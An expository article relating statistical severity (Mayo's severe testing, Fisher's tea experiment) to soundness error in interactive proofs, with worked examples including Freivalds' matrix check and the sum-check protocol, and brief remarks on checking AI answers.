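# Soundness error in interactive proofs as a measure of how severe a test is

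## Severe tests and interactive proofs: the basic ideas

In the philosophy of statistics, a severe test of a claim is one that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. In computational complexity theory, which studies the time, memory and other resources needed to solve problems, an interactive proof is a procedure in which one party (the verifier) questions another (the prover) and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The soundness error of an interactive proof is the greatest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. Both fields therefore measure roughly the same risk, that a false claim will pass. This risk matters in practice to anyone who has to judge an answer they could not have worked out themselves, including many answers from AI systems.

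### Eight cups of tea

A small experiment can introduce both ideas. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of a chapter that the statistician Ronald Fisher first published in 1935, describes a lady who says she can tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter mixes eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and gives them to her in random order. She knows that there are four of each and has to sort them. Fisher required the order to come from cards, dice or a printed table of random numbers, not from anyone's choice.

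Suppose she has no such ability. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups in order, and each group of four can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible groups. Only one is correct, so she sorts all eight cups correctly with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%.

A near miss is much weaker evidence. She knows there are four cups of each kind, so a mistake in one group forces a mistake in the other. Getting "three right" therefore means picking three of the four milk-first cups (4 ways) and one of the four others (4 ways), which gives 16 possible selections.

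| Milk-first cups she finds | Groups that give this score | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 (24%) |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 (76%) |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 (99%) |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 (100%) |

If three out of four correct were enough, nearly a quarter of people with no ability would pass. LSU's course notes, *Statistical Experiments, Randomization, Hypotheses and Significance*, describe such a test as "not very good".

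Her chance of guessing correctly is 1/70 even if she favours some groups over others, as any real person would, such as the first four cups or the thinner ones. Fisher took the cups, their temperatures and her habits as given, and supposed that they might even make it certain which group she will choose. The experimenter then draws at random which four cups get the milk first. Every group of four is equally likely, so the draw matches her choice with probability exactly 1/70, and no way of guessing improves on that. The experimenter also does not have to make the cups identical in every other respect, which Fisher thought impossible.

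What does break the test is anything that travels with the milk. If the milk-first cups all had sugar in them as well, a taster with no sense for milk would still put the four sweet cups together, and would only have to guess which group was which. Fisher put the chance of a perfect score in that case at 35 in 70. (A taster who had heard about the sugar beforehand would not need to guess at all.)

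### Severity

The philosopher Karl Popper held that data support a claim only if they result from serious attempts to refute it. Mayo (2006) calls this the severity principle and notes that people well outside Popper's school accept something like it, although it has proved notoriously difficult to spell out. Popper spoke of sincere attempts, but sincerity cannot be what makes an attempt serious, since a researcher may sincerely look for a flaw with a method that has no chance of finding it. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) says that Popper had the right intuition but never adequately worked it out.

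Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made the requirement statistical. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". That probability is the severity with which C passed. The requirement now depends on a property of the procedure that other people can examine, rather than on the researcher's attitude.

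Mayo and Spanos (2011) give an example in *Error Statistics*. George's friends want to know whether he gained weight in Paris, so they weigh him before and after the trip on several well-calibrated scales, each of which easily registers a difference when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. None of the scales shows a change. That is good evidence that he has gained no more than some small amount, because if he had gained more, at least one of the scales would almost certainly have shown it. A scale with a stuck needle would also have shown no change, but its reading would not be evidence about his weight because it could not have detected a gain.

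Severity is the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim than the one observed, if the claim were false. In the tea experiment, that probability is 69/70 after a perfect score, because a taster with no ability does worse 69 times out of 70. After three right it is 53/70, or about 76%. The experiment is the same both times, so severity must also depend on the result, which is why Mayo and Spanos define it for a test, a result and a claim together. Rubin (2025) treats Popper's severity and Mayo's as separate notions. Mayo's is the one to compare with soundness error, because it is a probability.

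### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists developed a similar arrangement while working on different problems. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed interactive proofs, and László Babai independently proposed a closely related system. *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Ré, 2004) explains that their aims differed. Babai started from ordinary written proofs that are easy to check, and wanted to let the checker use randomness. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff came from cryptography and wanted zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that something is true without revealing anything else. Quanta Magazine's *How Do You Prove a Secret?* compares the procedure to an interrogation, which is a fair comparison if the interrogator can use randomness.

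*Toda's Theorem, Interactive Proofs*, a set of lecture notes by Bun (2023), illustrates this with a second tasting experiment. Victor has two burgers, supposedly a traditional Whopper and a meatless Impossible Whopper. He cannot tell them apart, but his friend Peggy says that she can, and she wants to convince him that the burgers really are different. Victor tosses a coin where she cannot see it, gives her a bite of the burger it selects, and asks which one it was. He accepts her claim if she answers correctly.

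The standard terms all fit this case:

- The *claim* is that the burgers differ.
- The *prover* is Peggy, who asserts the claim and answers questions, and who may be lying or mistaken.
- The *verifier* is Victor, who asks, checks, and then accepts or rejects.
- The *coins* are the verifier's random choices. They are private if the prover does not see them, as here, and public if she does.
- *Completeness* is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. If the burgers differ and Peggy can taste it, she is always right, so completeness is 1.
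- *Soundness* is the guarantee on the other side: no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, except with some limited probability. That probability is the soundness error. If the burgers are the same, the bite carries no information about the coin, and Peggy is right half the time whatever she does. The soundness error is 1/2.

In Fisher's experiment, the lady is the prover, the experimenter is the verifier, and the random order of the cups supplies the coins, which must stay private. If only a perfect score counts as a pass, a taster without the ability passes with probability 1/70. Fisher's argument about randomisation establishes this for every such taster and every way of guessing, which is very close to a soundness guarantee.

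The fit is looser for completeness. Fisher could calculate how often a taster with no ability passes, but not how often a genuine one does, because "she can tell the difference" does not specify how reliably. He imagined the lady objecting that she had only claimed to be right more often than not, and that a single mistake would make her fail. His remedy was a bigger experiment. With twelve cups, six of each kind, the test can allow one mistake in each group and still pass a pure guesser only 37 times in 924, or 4%, which is within experimenters' usual limit of 5%.

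The other difference is that Peggy's claim is about the burgers, while the lady's is about herself. Interactive proofs normally establish facts about something other than the prover, but they can also establish facts about the prover. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes up Stuart Shieber's suggestion that the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine to see whether it converses like a person, is an early interactive protocol that would prove a capacity of the prover. The tea tasting also tests a capacity of the prover. For a claim of this sort, the verifier must guard against every prover who lacks the capacity.

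Bun shows that a verifier without coins gains nothing from interaction, because the prover can work out every question in advance and the whole conversation can be replaced by a written document that the verifier reads. In a protocol like the burger test, the coins must also stay hidden. Aaronson discusses a mathematical version in which a wizard is the prover and a king is the verifier. He points out that a wizard who could look into the king's study and see the coin would answer every challenge correctly, whether or not the claim was true. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the physical assumption that the prover can't see the coin. Similarly, sugar in the milk-first cups would identify them to a taster who couldn't otherwise tell the difference.

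### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Victor cannot taste the difference between the burgers, but he does not need to, because he tossed the coin and so knows the right answer to his own question. Fisher's experimenter does not need a good palate either. A verifier can be much weaker than the prover mainly because it only has to ask questions whose answers it already knows or can easily check, and that a prover with a false claim could not answer reliably.

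Complexity theorists require the verifier to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, but they set no limit on the prover's computing power. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the prover as an army of students who can work all night and whose labour costs nothing. Aaronson's wizard is "all-powerful but untrustworthy". Giving the prover unlimited power makes the guarantee stronger, because a bound that holds against an unlimited liar also holds against every weaker one, and against anyone who is merely mistaken.

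A person who asks an AI system a hard question is often in the verifier's position. The system may have searched far more possibilities than the person could retrace, and the person may have no independent way to reach the answer. A wrong answer could be a mistake or an attempt to mislead, and the person usually cannot tell which. A check with a small soundness error would make this matter less, because it limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer in either case. Cryptographers already study a version of this problem in cloud computing. Kalai (2025), in *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems*, asks how someone who stores data on a possibly untrusted platform can know that the platform ran a computation on the data as instructed. Bun mentions one answer, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum that lets a customer check certain large computations in time roughly proportional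 to the size of the input. The comparison with AI is limited, because many questions people ask AI systems lack the exact specification that a computation has.

A complexity class is a set of problems that some kind of procedure can solve within a stated limit on resources. IP is the class of problems that an efficient verifier can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class that an ordinary computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no comparable limit on time. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, states that these classes are the same. Aaronson's examples of problems in PSPACE include perfect play in board games such as Hex and Reversi, on boards of any size. A verifier who could never work through all the possible games can therefore still check a claim about which player wins.

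None of this yet shows that soundness error measures severity. The first question is whether the two notions match at all, since soundness error is fixed before anyone runs the test and covers the worst possible prover, while severity concerns a particular result. The second is how far repeating the test can reduce the error, and whether a clever prover can stop repetition from working. An error of 1/2 is far too large to be useful, so repetition is the obvious cure. Fisher considered it too. Two or more perfect scores in ten sessions would come up by luck less than 1% of the time, provided that the experimenter also counts the failed sessions. The last question is how much of the guarantee still holds when the verifier is a suite of software tests or a laboratory experiment, where no theorem covers every possible wrong answer and the cups may differ in some unintended way, such as sugar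 in some of them.

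## Reading soundness error as severity

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, break severity into two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test T with a result x₀ if:

- S-1: x₀ agrees with H, and
- S-2: if H were false, T would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well than x₀ does.

A footnote gives an equivalent form of S-2, which says that if H were false, T would very rarely have produced a result that agrees with H at least as well as x₀ does. SEV(T, x₀, H) stands for the probability in S-2.

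For soundness, let L be the set of true claims of some kind, so that a claim x is false when it lies outside L. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, requires the verifier to reject every x outside L with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows. A strategy is any rule that picks the next message from the claim and the conversation so far, however long the rule would take to compute. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, write the same condition with a general upper bound on the chance of acceptance. The soundness error of a verifier V is the smallest bound that works:

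ε = sup Pr[V accepts x after questioning P],

where x ranges over all claims outside L and P over all provers. The supremum (sup) of a collection of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Usually it is just the maximum, but an endless series of ever better liars might approach a figure that no single liar reaches.

### The severity of an accepted claim

Suppose that the verifier reports only "accept" or "reject", and that it has accepted x. The hypothesis H is that x is true. Only one result would have agreed with H less well, namely a rejection, so the severity with which H has passed is the probability of a rejection if x is false. By the definition of ε, a false x gets past the verifier with probability at most ε, whichever prover is answering. The verifier therefore rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε, and

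SEV(V, accept, H) ≥ 1 − ε.

Soundness error can be read as a measure of severity using only the definitions in Mayo and Spanos and in Goldreich, though neither source makes the connection. In the burger test, a claim that passes after one bite does so with severity 1/2. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark in which language models play the prover, using protocols with soundness errors of at most 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million. A claim that passes one of these protocols does so with severity of at least 0.9999998.

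The result is an inequality because ε is the probability that the verifier accepts in the worst case, when the best cheating prover defends the false claim that is hardest to expose. The verifier would reject more often if the prover were weaker or the false claim were easier to expose.

The soundness bound covers every claim outside L, so a person who does not know whether x is in L still knows that the bound applies if it is not. They don't need to imagine different arithmetic to use it. This matters because "if x were false" is an odd supposition when x is a mathematical claim, since a true statement of arithmetic could not have been false.

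### A verifier that always rejects

A verifier that rejects every claim has a soundness error of zero, the best possible value, but it tests nothing because it gives true and false claims the same verdict. It also leaves no accepted claim for 1 − ε to apply to. Goldreich calls both soundness and completeness essential to the notion of a proof system, and this verifier has a completeness of zero.

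A slightly different verifier, which ignores the conversation and accepts each claim at random with probability 0.001, causes more trouble. Its soundness error is 0.001, and it will eventually accept some claim. That claim satisfies S-2 with probability 0.999, although the verdict did not depend on the claim at all.

Whether S-1 excludes this case, as it must, depends on what "agrees" means. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, reports one version that she and Spanos have used, on which a result agrees with H only if it is more probable under H than under its denial. The lottery fails that condition because it accepts true and false claims equally often. The bound of 1 − ε therefore measures severity only where the verifier is more likely to accept a true claim from an honest prover than to accept a false one.

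That condition is still weak, since a verifier that accepts true claims twice in a thousand tries and false claims once would meet it. In a comment on Mayo's blog post *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018), a reader suggested strengthening S-1 to require that H, if true, would fit the data this well with high probability. Mayo replied that she wanted a general requirement whose details people could fill in for each case. Complexity theorists impose something like the reader's version. Goldreich requires completeness of 1, and Shu and colleagues allow each kind of error a probability of at most 1/3.

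Rejections are harder to interpret than acceptances. In Mayo's scheme, severity also applies when a hypothesis is rejected, because its denial has then passed a test. The severity of "x is false" after a rejection would be the probability of an acceptance if x were true, but completeness guarantees a high probability only for an honest and able prover. A prover with a true claim can answer badly, by mistake or on purpose, so the verifier can't tell from a rejection whether the claim is false or the prover failed to defend it.

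### Eighteen passes out of twenty

Most tests give a score as well as a verdict. Suppose the verifier runs 20 rounds, each of which passes a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever happened in the earlier rounds, and the claim passes 18 of the 20. A less favourable result would have been 17 passes or fewer, so severity is 1 minus the probability that a false claim passes at least 18.

If the prover does as well as the bound allows, each round is a fair coin toss. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 tosses. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 heads, 20 have 19, and one has 20, which makes 211. The probability of at least 18 heads is 211/1,048,576, or about 0.0002, so the severity is at least about 0.9998.

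The prover can't do better by varying its chance of passing from round to round. Suppose each round draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the false claim passes if the number is below p, where p may depend on the history but never exceeds 1/2. If the same number also decides a coin toss, with heads for anything below 1/2, then every pass is also a head, so there can't be more passes than heads.

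| Passes in 20 rounds | Greatest chance that a false claim does this well | Severity, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |
| 19 | 0.00002 | 0.99998 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The calculation depends on each round's bound holding "whatever happened in the earlier rounds". If a single coin toss at the start settled all 20 rounds, each round would pass a false claim half the time, and so would all 20 together. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a person who questions a language model. They require the bound for each round to hold after every possible dialogue, because the model's answers can influence the person's next question. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) likewise bounds the chance of accepting an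 incorrect bit "given any preceding transcript".

A pass mark turns the score back into a verdict. *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2012) starts from protocols that are only somewhat more likely to accept true claims than false ones, and reports that parallel repetition with a threshold reduces the error for a single prover. If the pass mark here is 15, the soundness error ε is 0.021, and this value is fixed before the test begins. A claim with 15 passes and a claim with 20 get the same verdict and the same ε, but the severity is at least 0.979 for the first and at least 0.999999 for the second.

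### Mayo's water plant

Severity in statistics depends on the result in the same way. In Mayo's example, an accident has damaged a water plant's cooling system. The water the plant discharges should average no more than about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so their mean has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The observed mean is 152 degrees.

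It is simpler to count in degrees above 150. Call the true mean μ; the observed mean is then 2. For a claim of the form "μ is greater than m", a less favourable result would have been a lower observed mean, so

SEV(μ > m) = Pr(observed mean ≤ 2, if μ = m) = Φ(2 − m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. This gives 0.977 for μ > 0, 0.841 for μ > 1, 0.5 for μ > 2 and 0.159 for μ > 3. The data are good evidence that the water is warmer than 150 degrees and poor evidence that it is warmer than 153, which Mayo imagines would be an emergency for the ecosystem.

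The claim μ > m is false for every value of μ from m downwards, but the calculation uses only μ = m. Mayo explains that a cooler true mean would make a low reading even more probable. Of the values that make the claim false, μ = m is thus the most likely to produce a reading this high, so the calculation uses the worst case. Soundness error is also a worst case, but over a much larger set of possibilities, which includes every strategy of a hostile prover.

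### Power and type II error

In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of testing, which Mayo and Spanos reinterpret, the tester fixes a cutoff in advance. At the plant, the inspectors would reject the null hypothesis, μ ≤ 0, if the observed mean exceeded 1.96. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here happens at most 2.5% of the time. A type II error is failing to reject a false one. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and here it depends on how far μ is above 0.

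Soundness error can be a type I or a type II error, depending on which hypothesis is the null. If the null hypothesis is "the claim is false", as in the tea tasting, accepting a false claim is a type I error, and completeness is the test's power. If the null is "the claim is true", the soundness error ε is the maximum probability of a type II error, and the test's power is at least 1 − ε.

Power and severity are easy to confuse. In The Bactra Review's review of Mayo's 1996 book, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, the reviewer admits to having treated them as the same "in a fit of stupidity" until Mayo pointed out the mistake. Power uses the cutoff that the tester chose beforehand, while severity uses the observed result as the cutoff.

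Suppose the observed mean had been −1, well below the cutoff. The claim that μ is no greater than 1 would then have severity 0.977, because if μ were 1 or more, the observed mean would have been higher than −1 with at least that probability. The test's power against μ = 1 is only 0.169, which on its own would suggest that the evidence for the claim is weak. Mayo and Spanos work the same case in other units and show that power is a lower bound on severity whenever the test fails to reject. When it does reject, 1 minus the power against μ = m is a lower bound on the severity of μ > m. With an observed mean of 2 and m = 1, the bound is 0.831 and the severity is 0.841.

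The figure 1 − ε is a lower bound on severity. It depends only on the pass mark and holds for every accepted claim, but it usually understates the severity of the test for claims that passed easily.

The severity bound of 1 − ε can also be too high for someone who knows more than the verdict, though it is safe when "accept" is all that anyone has learned. Imagine a verifier that runs a perfect check 49 times in 50 and otherwise accepts without checking. Its soundness error is 0.02, so an accepted claim has a severity of at least 0.98. But if the records show that the verifier skipped the check this time, any false claim would have passed, and the severity is zero. Mayo and Spanos say that severity explains what is wrong with certain mixed tests that Neyman and Pearson's principles allow. Mayo regards good performance over many uses as necessary for severity but not sufficient.

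### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in the water plant example depend on a model of how measurements vary, which Mayo assumes is a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. A commenter, Laurie, objected that the readings might instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With the same standard deviation and type I error, a test based on the median could then reject at 151.5 degrees instead of 152. Changing the assumption alone had made the test more sensitive. "Models import severity", Laurie wrote. Mayo replied that she had deliberately chosen the simplest standard example and that a model's assumptions need their own tests.

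In an interactive proof, the probabilities come from the verifier's own coin tosses. The bound on soundness error assumes nothing about how the prover behaves, so it doesn't depend on having a correct model of the prover. It does assume that the coins are fair and, in protocols like the burger test, that the prover can't see them.

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar contrast among methods for checking AI answers. Some methods calibrate an automatic evaluator on labelled examples, so their guarantees hold only to the extent that new questions resemble those examples. A soundness bound limits the chance of accepting any given false claim, not just the average chance across tasks. But someone has to prove the bound for the task in question, and it may be far too pessimistic about a prover that is careless rather than deceptive, because it has to hold against the most skilful deceptive prover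 possible.

### The many ways to be false

S-2 contains the phrase "if H were false", and most interesting hypotheses can be false in many ways. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* (Uchii, 2001) shows why this is a problem, using a version of the tea tasting in which the lady judges one cup at a time. Let H be the hypothesis that she is guessing, so that she is right with probability 0.5, and suppose the only other possible probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. If H is false, the probability that she judges the next cup correctly could be any of these four. If they have equal weight, their average is 0.5, the same as the probability if H is true.

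Uchii wrongly adds that the same coincidence would hold for any evidence. Two correct judgments in a row have probability 0.25 if she is guessing, and about 0.41 averaged over the alternatives. Uchii's main objection still holds, though, because a single probability for "if H were false" depends on how the alternatives are weighted, and Mayo, who treats probabilities as frequencies, has no grounds for choosing the weights. According to Uchii, Mayo replies that severity must be high against each alternative separately. Uchii calls this a substantial revision of her definition and points out that the tester must then know all the alternatives in advance.

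The supremum in the definition of ε also takes each alternative separately, without needing a list of them. An exact definition of L determines which claims are false, so a proof can cover all of them at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule has to meet J requirements, and the organiser checks one at random. A schedule can break these requirements in an enormous number of combinations, but any wrong schedule breaks at least one, so it fails the check with probability at least 1/J, and the organiser doesn't have to judge which conflicts are likely.

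The supremum gives "if H were false" a definite meaning, but the resulting severity may still be too low to be useful. With 50 requirements, a schedule with a single conflict passes a random check 49 times in 50, so passing one check gives a severity of only 0.02. The same schedule would pass all of 200 independent random checks with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

Many scientific hypotheses are harder to test severely than the schedule. If H states that the lady is right exactly half the time, H is false even if she is right 50.01% of the time, and no tasting of practical length could distinguish the two rates. Whatever cutoff the tester chooses, the test's power against that alternative is barely higher than its chance of a type I error. Mayo's usual remedy is to test inequalities, such as μ > 1, and to report how large a departure from the null hypothesis the data support. The designer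 of an interactive proof has to find questions on which even a nearly true claim often fails.

### Glymour's result

The philosopher Clark Glymour argues in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026) that severity does not improve with more data. He considers one-sided tests like the one at the water plant and computes the severity of μ > m when m is the true value of μ. This severity is random because it depends on the sample. Glymour shows that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every sample size, so it is always as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. Power against a fixed alternative, by contrast, rises towards 1 as the sample grows.

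If μ = m, the severity of μ > m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To prove this, let F(x) be the probability that the observed mean is at most x when μ = m. The severity of μ > m is F applied to the observed mean. When μ = m, the observed mean is a random draw from the distribution that F describes, and applying a continuous distribution's own F to a random draw from it always gives a uniform result.

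A tester who accepts any claim with severity above a fixed threshold λ will therefore mistakenly accept μ > m with probability 1 − λ, however large the sample. Glymour concludes that the threshold must rise towards 1 as the sample grows for the probability of this mistake to approach zero.

The mathematics is right, but the claim is a special case. If μ equals m, then "μ is greater than m" is false by the smallest possible margin, and no amount of data will reliably show that it is false. For any other fixed claim of this form, severity does converge. The table gives the median severity, which half of all samples would exceed, when the true μ is 1 and single measurements have a standard deviation of 10, as at the water plant.

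| Claim | 100 measurements | 400 measurements | 900 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ > 0 (true) | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| μ > 1 (just false) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| μ > 2 (false) | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

The middle row corresponds to a property of p-values that statisticians already know. The severity of μ > m is 1 minus the p-value for testing μ ≤ m. Mayo notes that this p-value falls below any number p with probability p when the null hypothesis holds at its boundary, μ = m. A tester who requires a severity of 0.95 will therefore pass a false claim of this form at most 5% of the time.

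Glymour extends the result to tests that fail to reject the null hypothesis, but in that case severity is uniformly distributed only if one computes it for every sample, including those that led to a rejection. Mayo and Spanos showed that among samples that did not lead to a rejection, severity is never lower than the test's power, which goes to 1 as the sample size grows. With 2,500 measurements and a true μ of 1, the test fails to reject μ ≤ 0 only about once in 800 times, and the severity computed at μ = 1 is above 0.998 in all of those cases.

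What remains of the result applies directly to repeated rounds. If a verifier accepts whenever severity reaches 0.95, and a false claim passes each round with probability 1/2, the verifier needs 5 passes in 5 rounds, 15 in 20, or 59 in 100. The false claim is then accepted with probability 3.1%, 2.1% or 4.4% respectively. The extra rounds let the verifier tolerate more failures without making it harder to fool.

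By contrast, when a verifier insists on a pass in every round, Goldreich gives the soundness error over k successive rounds as 2⁻ᵏ, because the errors multiply. An accepted claim therefore has a severity of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 after one round, 0.97 after five and 0.999999 after twenty. The all-must-pass rule thus raises the threshold with the amount of data, as Glymour requires. However, each added round also makes the rule more likely to reject an honest prover who occasionally makes mistakes. A prover who answers each question correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, passes 20 rounds 82% of the time and 100 rounds only 37% of the time.

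## Randomised checks that catch every false claim

An organiser who checks one of a schedule's 50 requirements at random has a 2% chance of finding the only one that fails. Longer lists make this worse. If a schedule breaks exactly one of 1,000 requirements, a single random check finds the conflict with probability 1/1,000, and k independent checks all miss it with probability 0.999ᵏ. Getting the probability of a miss below 0.001 takes 6,905 checks, almost seven times as many as checking the whole list once. Even without repeats, an organiser who has checked 999 different requirements still misses the conflict with probability 1/1,000.

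Spot checks are weak mainly because a false claim may fail only one requirement, not because the list is long. If 100 of the 1,000 requirements failed, 66 random checks would bring the error below 0.001, and if half of them failed, ten would. A better check has to make a single small error show up in many places. Zhang and colleagues mention a well-known example, a test of matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

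### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices A and B is to combine every row of A with every column of B, which takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose someone hands over a matrix C and claims that AB = C. Freivalds' test goes like this:

1. Toss n coins to get a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
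3. Multiply C by r, and accept the claim if Cr equals A(Br).

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the verifier does this three times without computing AB. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The claimed C is the same except that its last entry is 51. There are four possible columns r:

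| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The verifier accepts the false claim with probability 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) states the general result that whenever AB ≠ C, a random column r of zeros and ones gives A(Br) = Cr with probability at most 1/2.

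To see why, let D = AB − C, so that the verifier accepts exactly when Dr is zero. If the claim is false, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is then d·rⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other entries of r. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for rⱼ last. Then s is already fixed, and the i-th entry will be either s or s + d. At most one of these is zero because d is nonzero, so the verifier rejects the claim with probability at least one half. This holds for any nonzero D, however many entries of C are wrong and however the errors arose.

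The entries of r can also come from a larger set, such as a field, which is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). One example is the numbers 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. If rⱼ is a random element of a field F, then d·rⱼ + s is zero for only one of the |F| possible values, so the soundness error falls to 1/|F|, the bound that *Maverick* (2026) gives. In the example, the false C now passes only if the second entry of r is 0, which has probability 1/101. With a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the soundness error of one run is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The field must be large enough for the numbers involved, since a verifier who works modulo 101 can't tell 50 from 151.

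Randomness is what makes the bound hold for every false claim. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) compares the test with an older, deterministic scheme by Huang and Abraham, which relies on checksums. Even for 2 × 2 matrices, infinitely many patterns of error leave the checksums intact. Adding 1 to the top left and bottom right entries of a correct product and subtracting 1 from the other two, for example, leaves every row sum and column sum unchanged. A verifier who compares only those sums will accept this false product every time, so its acceptance has a severity of zero against that error. Freivalds' test rejects the same product whenever the two entries of r differ, which is half the time. (The bound does assume that whoever wrote C didn't know r.)

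*Maverick*, a paper on verifying the computations of language models, points out that the test saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single column. Computing that product and checking it each take n² multiplications.

### The sum-check protocol

In Freivalds' test, the prover supplies only C. For harder claims, the verifier must ask further questions, and the standard method is the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables has a stated sum over all inputs of zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so for n = 50 the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms.

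Sums like this matter because logical formulas can be written as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "y and z" becomes yz and "not y" becomes 1 − y. Summing the polynomial over all 0/1 inputs gives the number of ways to make the formula true. Counting them is very hard in general, and the protocol that checks such counts was the main step towards Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE.

The protocol relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and each point a where it is zero contributes a factor (X − a), so it can be zero at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a random element of a field F, the two polynomials agree there with probability at most d/|F|.

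Take g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ over the field of 101 elements. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so their sum is 3. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 4.

In round 1, the verifier asks for the polynomial obtained by summing g over x₂ and leaving x₁ as a variable X. The true answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X = 3X. The verifier will add the answer's values at 0 and 1 and compare the total with the claimed sum, 4. The true answer gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the check would fail. To pass, the prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, such as 4X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.

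The verifier now draws a random r₁ from the field, say 7, and evaluates the prover's polynomial there. It gets 28, while the true polynomial gives 21. This replaces the prover's false claim about the whole sum with a false claim about a smaller one, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 28.

In round 2, the verifier asks for g(7, X) as a polynomial. The correct answer is 7X + 7, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 21 instead of the required 28, so the prover has to lie again. It sends 14X + 7, whose values add up to 7 + 21 = 28. The verifier draws r₂ = 5 and gets 77 from the prover's polynomial. No variables remain, so the verifier can compute g(7, 5) = 35 + 7 = 42 itself. The two values differ, so it rejects.

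| Step | True polynomial or value | Prover's version | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 | |
| Round 1 | 3X | 4X | checks that 0 + 4 = 4, draws r₁ = 7 |
| Value at 7 | 21 | 28 | |
| Round 2 | 7X + 7 | 14X + 7 | checks that 7 + 21 = 28, draws r₂ = 5 |
| Value at 5 | 42 | 77 | computes g(7, 5) = 42 and rejects |

The false claim passes only if the verifier draws a random point where the prover's polynomial agrees with the true one. In round 1, 4X and 3X agree only at 0, which the verifier draws with probability 1/101. If it had drawn r₁ = 0, the remaining claim would have been g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) = 0, which is true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The second round gives the prover another 1/101 chance, so the false claim passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. The exact probability for this prover is 201/10,201, slightly less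 than 2/101, because the second chance matters only if the first fails. No other prover can do better, since a false polynomial of degree 1 agrees with the true one at no more than one point.

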